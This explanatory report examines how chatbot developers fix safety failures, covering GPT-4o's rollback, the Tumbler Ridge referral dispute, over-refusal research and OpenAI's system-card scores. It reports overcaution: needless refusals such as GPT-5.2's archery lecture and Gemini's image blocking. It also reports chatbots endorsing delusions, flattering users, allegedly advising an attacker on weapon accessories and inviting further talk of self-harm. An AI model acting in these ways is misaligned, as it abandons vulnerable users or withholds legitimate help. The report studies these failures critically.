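On 26 August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. By then, the company was again selling access to GPT-4o, the model it had measured as worse. The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back may have included some of the users most dependent on it, but OpenAI has published no figures on this.

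Rerouting sensitive messages reduced the danger, because a GPT-4o user in distress might get an answer from a different model. It also annoyed some subscribers, who were paying for GPT-4o's warmth and noticed the chatbot's manner change mid-conversation, probably when they wanted that warmth most.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI made no change to the API at the time, so other companies could keep using GPT-4o in their own products.

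OpenAI could have set an end date for GPT-4o when it brought the model back. There was reason to move slowly, since a person who relies on a chatbot every night might cope badly if it vanished without notice, as it did in August. But OpenAI eventually gave 15 days' notice, and the roughly five months before that gave people time to become more attached. The delay may also matter in court, because the coordinated lawsuits arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families.

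### Tumbler Ridge and the accounts already on file

OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, eight months before the shooting of 10 February 2026, but didn't tell the police. It has since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would now report the account. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that mental health and law enforcement experts had begun helping with the criteria "several months ago". She didn't say when the new criteria took effect, or whether OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already banned.

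If the new standard took effect before 10 February, reviewing past cases against it might have led to a call to the police in time. This would have been much easier than searching all of ChatGPT's traffic, because staff could have started with the accounts that reviewers had considered for referral and rejected. OpenAI evidently still had enough information in late February to decide that this account met the new standard. The police might not have acted on an old report, and some of the account holders would have been harmless. Still, a company that lowers its threshold because it missed dangerous people has good reason to recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one. No public record shows that OpenAI did so.

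The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed her second account. O'Leary promised that the company would also periodically reassess its thresholds for detecting violence. Canada's justice minister warned that new AI rules could follow if OpenAI didn't act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

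New allegations suggest that the chatbot's replies may have been part of the problem. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, summarises a *Mother Jones* investigation alleging that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. Any chats after the June ban would have been on another account, presumably the one OpenAI missed. If the allegations are true, looser referral criteria would fix only part of the problem, and the model would also need retraining.

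Official investigators are still waiting for details from OpenAI. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for information about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The provincial government has also sued OpenAI, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). No court has ruled on that claim, and its truth would depend on what the officers could have learned and legally done in June 2025.

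#### The case against reporting more people

Many people write about violence without planning any. They may be writing a novel, describing a nightmare or venting about an employer. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 users with violent conversations, of whom 10 are planning an attack. If the reviewers report 90% of the planners and 5% of everyone else to the police, they will report nine planners and about 500 people who weren't planning anything.

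A police visit can be frightening, and dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear one may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and some may tell nobody else. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm to the police for privacy reasons, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Its rules for threats to other people were already less protective of users' privacy, because a possible victim has interests too.

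In September 2026, the same month British Columbia sued, two ChatGPT users made the opposite complaint in a proposed class action, alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Careful referral requires someone to read the conversation, so a company can't fully satisfy both complaints.

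OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having a small trained team read only the most serious cases, and by publishing how many referrals turn out to be justified. The police would have to supply that figure. Without it, no one can tell whether the looser criteria find more attackers or mostly lead to more police visits to people like the novelist.

### Changing who may use the chatbot

Character.AI and Meta responded to reports of harm to minors partly by restricting access. Restricting access can be faster than retraining because the company doesn't have to decide what a good reply would be.

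According to the plaintiffs' petition in San Francisco Superior Court's coordinated proceeding, the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company was filed in October 2024, against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI announced a helpline pop-up and changes to its models for minors that month, and a separate model for teenagers in December. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It first limited teenagers to two hours of such chat a day, then reduced the limit over time until the ban took full effect on 25 November, 13 months after the lawsuit.

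The company first tried to make its chatbots safe for teenagers. Its later ban on open-ended chats for under-18s suggests that it had lost confidence in that approach, or at least in its ability to defend it. Under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters. Adults kept the open-ended chats, so the ban did not protect vulnerable 19-year-olds.

Meta made changes in smaller steps. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors, the company blocked some of this role-play on accounts registered to minors. In August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted romantic or sensual chats with children. Meta removed that passage and said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters they could use. In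 January 2026, it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the general Meta AI assistant.

In Meta's case, the written rules were part of the original problem, so retraining a model to follow them more closely would have made it worse.

Limits on children's access work only if the company knows which users are children. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date gets the adult version, and software that guesses ages from behaviour will mistake some adults for children. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had defined one ideal behaviour for all users and was adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. It began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026.

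### Who pays for what live use reveals?

Developers argue that some harms appear only when real people use a system. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test designed for the earlier users could easily have missed the problem. Even a large test can miss rare failures.

Critics reply that users suffer the harm that leads to these discoveries, often without knowing that they are taking part. The petition in San Francisco Superior Court alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". Eight US states made similar complaints when they sued the company on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and also of rushing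 from one release to the next despite insiders' warnings.

In other lawsuits, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals misuse factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

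The developers' argument is strongest for failures nobody had imagined. It is much weaker for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been testing for since 2022, and for long conversations, which a developer can simulate before release. It also can't justify harm that continues after the company has recognised the problem.

Much of the harm from a problem can come after the company has recognised it. In an invented example, a new model harms one user in every 100,000 conversations, one in 20 of those users reports it, and the company recognises the pattern after five reports. About 100 people will have been harmed by then, however many people use the model. The number harmed after that depends on how many more conversations take place before the company fixes the problem.

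| Release and response | Days to recognise the problem | Further days until it stops | People harmed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million conversations a day, then retraining | 1 | 49 | 5,000 |
| 10 million conversations a day, then a rollback | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 100,000 conversations a day, then retraining | 100 | 49 | 149 |

In the first row, the problem harms 100 people before it is found in live use, and another 4,900 during the slow repair. A rollback or a temporary block would prevent nearly all of that harm, as long as the older version doesn't have the same fault.

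The small release in the third row does best, but the company would need to keep the new model from 99% of its users for about five months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release new models every few weeks or months, so none of them is likely to wait that long to receive five complaints.

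## When does a fix make a chatbot too cautious?

A developer rushing to stop one kind of harm can easily block harmless requests, such as an electrician's question about a flickering street lamp. Google over-corrected in this way with Gemini's image generator in February 2024. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the generator to avoid problems seen in earlier ones, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted it to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. But the tuning made no exception for requests where that variety was inappropriate, such as those set in a particular historical period. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts. Google switched off pictures of people three weeks after launch and promised extensive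 testing before their return. It began restoring them about six months later, first for paying users.

### Why refusals spread

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples don't mark which part of the request is harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is the harmful part, but training also links the refusal to the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

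To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each training request. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet legally. They tested a version of Llama 3 that had already been altered to refuse very little. It refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. GPT-4o also wrote vaguer versions that had less in common with the originals. The trained Llama model still refused 96% of the vaguest, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

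Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a mathematical account of the spread. When a model learns to refuse a harmful request *x*, its reply to another request *x*′ shifts as well, roughly in this proportion:

change in the probability of refusing *x*′ ∝ K(*x*′, *x*)

K measures how similarly two requests affect the model's weights during training. The researchers found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. K also stayed fairly stable throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two kinds of request apart.

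The researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Two of the models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. During part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a plain question about how hurricanes form.

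Refusals can also spread from one subject to others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda but still answer factual questions about an election. They generated about 40,000 harmful political requests and had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write a refusal to each. A second model checked the refusals. After one attempt, 20% of the requests still lacked a usable refusal, so the system retried those with stronger instructions until only 0.2% remained. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals.

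| | Before training | After training on political refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe replies, average of three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused on XSTest | 2% | 74% |

XSTest is a benchmark that includes 250 harmless requests with alarming words or topics. The model refused 5 of them before training and 185 afterwards.

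After a lesson about politics, the model gave fewer unsafe replies on general safety tests, but it also refused more requests needlessly. Those tests alone can't show that the model became safer on every subject, because a model that refused everything would also give almost no unsafe replies. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the improvement in safety from the rise in needless refusals.

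### Choosing better examples

The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, but some requests work far better than others. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca with 248 harmless requests made from the refusal triggers in the harmful training data. The table shows the results for the altered Llama 3.

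| Share of requests | Before safety training | Refusals plus 22,000 generic examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

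The matched examples did much better with about 1% of the data, but they didn't solve the problem. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their level before training, but its figures are mostly above that level. The model also answered more harmful requests than it did with the generic data.

The training settings may partly explain why the generic examples performed so badly. Lu and colleagues mixed 20,000 examples from the same collection with their refusals, and their Llama 3 model still answered 59% of the harmless prompts that look harmful on OR-Bench.

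Closely matching the harmful and harmless examples seems to limit overcaution. When Xue and colleagues replaced the 248 examples with vaguer versions, the model became more cautious overall. It refused between 55% and 60% of general requests, up from 21%, and answered about 4% of harmful requests, down from 8%.

López-Ávila and colleagues wrote their examples in pairs, much as Sangfor did for its classifier. The two requests in each pair concern the same political subject, but one asks for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. The researchers added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Needless refusals fell from 507 to 64, but correct refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 1,414 to 1,350.

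How the helpful answers were produced also made a difference. With answers from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest requests. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers to almost the same requests, and another model checked them, the refusal rate was 5.2%, but unsafe replies rose modestly. The researchers changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so they can't tell which change reduced refusals.

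#### Refusing without the stock phrase

A developer can also rewrite the refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason after it. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

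| Reply to harmful requests in the training data | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both stock phrases and reasons refused because the information might cause harm. The model trained only on reasons gave steps, but when asked how to blow up a house, it warned that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with a home.

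The stock phrase is nearly the same in every example, so a model can learn to produce it whenever an alarming word appears. A reason that names the requested act has to change with the request. Kim and Kim found that even a friendly fixed opening made the model answer fewer look-alikes. With reasons alone, it answered 71% of them, but when every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", it answered only 44%. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal phrase, it answered 55%.

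In another experiment, the researchers added the stock phrase only to the 51 or so training examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions containing it, compared with 44 when no example had the phrase. The number of questions it answered containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" barely changed. In all five versions of the experiment, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing the targeted word, although it also answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose.

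Removing the phrase made the models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by four percentage points for Llama and six for another model, Mistral. On four sets of jailbreaks, the models trained on reasons did about as well as those trained on full refusals. A few extra failures may be tolerable when users ask for insults, but not when they ask for help with weapons.

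#### Separating the requests first

Lu and colleagues tried to teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before giving it the usual refusal training. They adjusted the model so that its internal representations of 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones moved apart.

With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the look-alikes on OR-Bench instead of 34%, while its rate of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the same look-alikes to the ordinary training data raised the share it answered to only 53%. The extra stage may have slightly reduced the model's writing quality, since a grader preferred its replies to those of the ordinary version in 46% of comparisons.

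All the models in these four studies are much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the tests mostly use single requests. A developer would still need to check whether a model that answers the balloon question sensibly becomes too cautious, or not cautious enough, by the ninetieth message of a conversation.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him acknowledging that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases.

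Complaints continued under a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT told them to take a breath, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026. The company acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy". It said the new model significantly reduced needless refusals and moralised less before answering.

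In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant first said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could make a weapon more effective. It offered a physics lesson, calculations with fictional numbers, or help with a story. It gave the standard formula for a projectile's range only after a long list of what it would and wouldn't do, and it ended by asking whether the user meant real archery.

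GPT-5.3 Instant's reply began with an offer to help and a request for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance. The model calculated a maximum range of about 845 metres without air resistance, and added that real arrows reach only 200 to 350 metres. The old model's refusal had offered little protection, because the same reply went on to give the formula behind this calculation.

OpenAI also compared replies to a user who couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old model opened with "you're not broken", which the company called unhelpful. The new one dropped that phrase but still reassured the user that people in this position usually have nothing wrong with them.

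OpenAI did not say what had made GPT-5.2 Instant so cautious. Altman's comment makes it plausible that mental-health training, such as the October 2025 update, contributed to the replies that told people to calm down, but he was describing an earlier period. The archery reply seems to have more to do with rules about weapons.

#### What happened to the safety scores?

The table uses results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). Each score is the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's content rules, in tests built from conversations its earlier models had handled poorly.

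| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's assessment of the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% | Regression |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% | Regression |
| Self-harm, simulated long chats | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% | Regression |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% | Regression with low statistical significance |
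| Violent wrongdoing | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% | Regression with low statistical significance |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% | On par or better |
| Emotional reliance, simulated long chats | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% | On par or better |

In the test, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 7.4% to 13.4% on sexual content and from 7.7% to 10.5% on self-harm. But the model's score on nonviolent wrongdoing improved by almost nine points. OpenAI doesn't say whether reducing refusals caused the increases in rule-breaking.

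The graphic violence score fell the most, but the statistical evidence for that fall was weaker, perhaps because the test contains fewer conversations. Later results support OpenAI's doubts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports recalculated scores, in which graphic violence improved from 76.6% for GPT-5.2 to 86.7% for GPT-5.3, while sexual content and self-harm still declined. OpenAI may have updated the models between the two sets of tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

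OpenAI also tested GPT-5.3 Instant on real users before launch and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. In its system card for GPT-5.1, the company explained that its offline evaluations typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. A model could get worse at recovering from such replies without doing noticeably worse in everyday chats. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the live trial may also have included too few people in danger to reveal an increase. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on additional safeguards in ChatGPT outside the model.

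The system card gives no score for over-refusal, the problem the update was meant to fix. Outsiders can therefore see which safety scores fell but not how many needless refusals OpenAI removed.

The new model scored 54.1% overall on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 realistic health conversations, down from 55.4%. It was 4.4 points better at asking for missing information but 10.1 points worse at handling emergencies, especially at judging when to ask questions before referring someone for care. OpenAI describes the same weakness in the web version of the card but doesn't mention emergencies.

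The next model, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored significantly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on sexual content (80.6%, down from 85.7%) and graphic violence (70.3%, down from 86.7%), while self-harm stayed about level. Updates in May and June then raised most of these scores. In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI recalculated scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Self-harm rose from 84.6% to 93.7% between the two, and sexual content rose from 88.8% to 97.0%.

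OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no figures for either improvement.

### How many needless refusals is one bad reply worth?

In a hypothetical example, 1,500 of a million conversations are risky, and the chatbot gives a bad reply in 20% of those, or 300. A fix cuts this to 5%, or 75, but also makes the chatbot refuse 0.5% of the other 998,500 conversations. The fix prevents 225 bad replies and adds about 5,000 needless refusals, or about 22 for each bad reply prevented.

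The general formula is:

needless refusals per bad reply avoided = (1 − *p*) × *q* / (*p* × *d*)

Here *p* is the share of conversations that are risky, *q* is the share of non-risky conversations in which the fix adds a refusal, and *d* is the fall in the rate of bad replies. As with a classifier's false alarms, even a tiny *q* produces many refusals. A fix that eliminated every bad reply but added refusals to 0.5% of non-risky conversations would lower the ratio only from 22 to 17.

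Suppose the developer trains a second version with closely matched harmless examples. It prevents slightly fewer bad replies but causes far fewer refusals.

| | First version | Version with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies in risky conversations | 5% | 7% |
| Bad replies avoided | 225 | 195 |
| Needless refusals added | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Needless refusals per bad reply avoided | 22 | 2.6 |

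The first version avoids 30 more bad replies but refuses about 4,500 more times, which is 150 extra refusals for each additional bad reply avoided. The average of 22 doesn't show how much higher the ratio is for those last 30.

Whether 150 is too many depends on what the replies are about. An archer who gets a lecture loses a minute, but someone whom a chatbot encourages to attempt suicide may die. Most people would accept a great many lectures to prevent that, but probably far fewer to stop a chatbot from overpraising a business plan. Not every bad reply leads to harm, and nobody knows the proportion well enough to say reliably how many lectures are worth accepting to prevent one bad reply.

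Some needless refusals are also dangerous. A person who asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with their prescribed tablets, and gets no answer, may guess. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and receives only a stock phrase may close the app and tell nobody else. OpenAI's main safety score would probably count the stock phrase as a success, because it measures only whether the model produced something the rules forbid.

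The refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. If all 5,000 fell among 20,000 conversations about medicines, a quarter of the people asking about them would get no answer, although the overall rate would still be 0.5%. Nurses and carers would often meet refusals, while most other users would notice no change. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal separately for the subjects closest to the harm it is trying to fix.

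Users complain much more readily about needless refusals than about flattery, so complaints are a poor guide to how cautious a chatbot should be. OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. A company that relies on such feedback may make its model too permissive.

But ignoring the complaints can also leave people less safe. A safer model protects only the people who use it, and some subscribers who found GPT-5 cold went back to GPT-4o.

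## How can a developer tell whether a fix reaches beyond the reported cases?

A fix can avoid over-refusal and still cover too few cases. For example, xAI told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and soon had to add the words "even when asked". Developers can look for these gaps by changing one feature of the reported conversation at a time and checking whether the fix still works.

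Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot after the lamp conversation, then collects 50 replies from the old model and 50 from the new one on each of five tests. These results are invented.

| Test | What the user writes | Bad replies, old model | Bad replies, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | The lamp conversation up to message 140, word for word | 40 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | The same story in different words | 39 | 3 |
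| Another language | The same story in Polish | 40 | 14 |
| Long conversation | The same story spread over 400 messages | 44 | 27 |
| Related harm | Number plates carry messages, and the user plans to confront a driver | 38 | 34 |

The fix is narrow, because the new model still encourages the user with the number plates in 34 of 50 replies, hardly better than before. Staff who ran only the first test would think the problem had gone.

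The failures probably need different remedies. Translated examples might be enough to fix the failure in Polish. Failures in long conversations are harder to fix, because safety training can weaken over hundreds of messages, as OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued. The failure involving number plates needs training examples with other delusions and other dangers.

Even 0 bad replies out of 50 rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* replies are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence therefore takes about 3,000 good replies in a row.

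### Run the old model again

The figures for the old model should come from a new run, not from the conversations users reported. People report conversations that went wrong, and a chatbot's replies vary, so the same model will often do better on a second attempt.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study used 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each user message, another model wrote the next reply, and a language model checked that reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

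The original chatbots showed delusion-related behaviour in 86.2% of the checks. GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, showed it in 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. The researchers had expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations. ChatGPT may also have given the model instructions or stored memories that the test lacked. A developer who compared a new model with the recorded replies could mistake this 36-point drop for an improvement, even if they had fixed nothing.

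### Why test cases must stay out of training

A model can pass a test from memory if it has trained on the same conversations, so the developer in the lamp case held some back from training. Test cases can also end up in the training data by accident, because a tester who uses the public app creates conversations that the company may later train on.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl on ChatGPT. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they switched off the setting "Improve model for everyone" so that OpenAI wouldn't train on the harmful replies. Keeping test conversations out of training also lets testers reuse the same test on the next model.

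A test can lose its value if the developer uses it to choose a version of the model, even if no conversation leaks. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 20%, and tries them all on the same 50 conversations. By luck, the best-scoring version will typically fail on about five, or 10%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the failure rate will seem to have halved. To avoid this, the developer can choose a version with one set of cases and measure it with a second, untouched set.

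### OpenAI's May 2026 update

OpenAI has widened at least one of its fixes. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The test used realistic long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and the published results concern users who ask for self-harm or suicide instructions. Those requests are dangerous regardless of what came before, so the test provides little evidence about how the models handle requests that look harmless unless read alongside an earlier message.

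OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes work on that second problem, both within one chat and across several. For example, a user might write on Monday that he sees no reason to go on, then ask on Thursday, in a new chat, how to find a permanent home for his dog. A model with access only to Thursday's chat will probably just recommend a rehoming charity.

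OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by calming the conversation down or withholding details. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long the model should take it into account.

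| OpenAI's internal tests | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe replies within one long chat | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement in safe replies across chats (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no baselines, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If 50% is a relative improvement, safe replies might have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, four in ten replies to people at risk would still be unsafe.

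The missing baseline can't have been above 67%, because a score higher than that would pass 100% if it rose by half. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the baseline was 50% or lower. Either way, the earlier system did far worse on this test than the 95% from October would suggest. The two results don't conflict, because the tests contain different conversations, and OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable. But a high score on one kind of long conversation is weak evidence of how a system will do on another.

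OpenAI also checked the notes themselves, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note could affect several later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

The update still wouldn't cover most of the lamp conversation, because OpenAI limited the work to acute dangers such as suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A man who spends two weeks decoding a street lamp might never say anything that leads the system to write a note. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible next steps.

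### What did independent tests find?

OpenAI designed the tests of its own updates. Outside researchers have since compared older and newer models on the same conversations, and their results vary with the type of harm.

#### Delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. The researchers tested each model both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, using the same 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

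In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 also timed its referrals better, suggesting outside help more often as the conversation went on, while GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered users more often than it challenged them.

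*DelusionEval* found further progress with a later model, GPT-5.4. The table compares it with the new run of GPT-4o.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Encouraging or enabling harm | 6.7% | under 1% |

This is good evidence that OpenAI's improvement extends beyond its own test cases, because the conversations came from real users and outsiders chose them. The researchers did receive funding from OpenAI and Google.

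The improvement weakened in longer conversations. The main test gave each model at most 20 messages of history. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. With a longer history, GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-related behaviour and discouraged violence less often. A developer that tested only short extracts would overestimate how well its fix worked for the people who talk to the chatbot most.

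Other companies' newer or larger models weren't always better either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed about twice as much relationship-related behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, as the smaller Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). All these figures rely on a language model's labels, which matched human labels about 78% of the time in earlier work.

#### Neighbouring harms

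The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 and GPT-4o to 52 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). The gap of 11 could be due to chance, but the test doesn't show that GPT-5 had improved on these requests, although it was less likely to reinforce delusions. The Center probably tested the August version of GPT-5, since Booth's article appeared only 12 days after OpenAI released the retrained one.

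They also objected that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, writes that they accused OpenAI of "trading safety for engagement". *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tests three versions of GPT-5 for this behavior by adding extra wording to each prompt and measuring how often the model invites the user to follow up on a dangerous subject.

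| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 88% | 90% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| Substance abuse | 92% | 91% | 69% |

GPT-5.1 came out after OpenAI's October retraining and still issued these invitations about nine times in ten. By GPT-5.2 they had mostly disappeared from replies about self-harm, but they remained in about two-thirds of replies about eating disorders and drugs. The October update focused on three areas, which included self-harm but not eating disorders or drugs. This pattern fits a fix that spreads only partly to neighbouring subjects, though the test can't show the cause.

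Some older tests can no longer show whether one model is safer than another. In *Beyond Simulations*, for example, every model scored close to 100% on a set of jailbreaks asking for self-harm methods. Developers need to replace such tests with harder ones, which is one reason scores from different years are difficult to compare.

#### After the first reply

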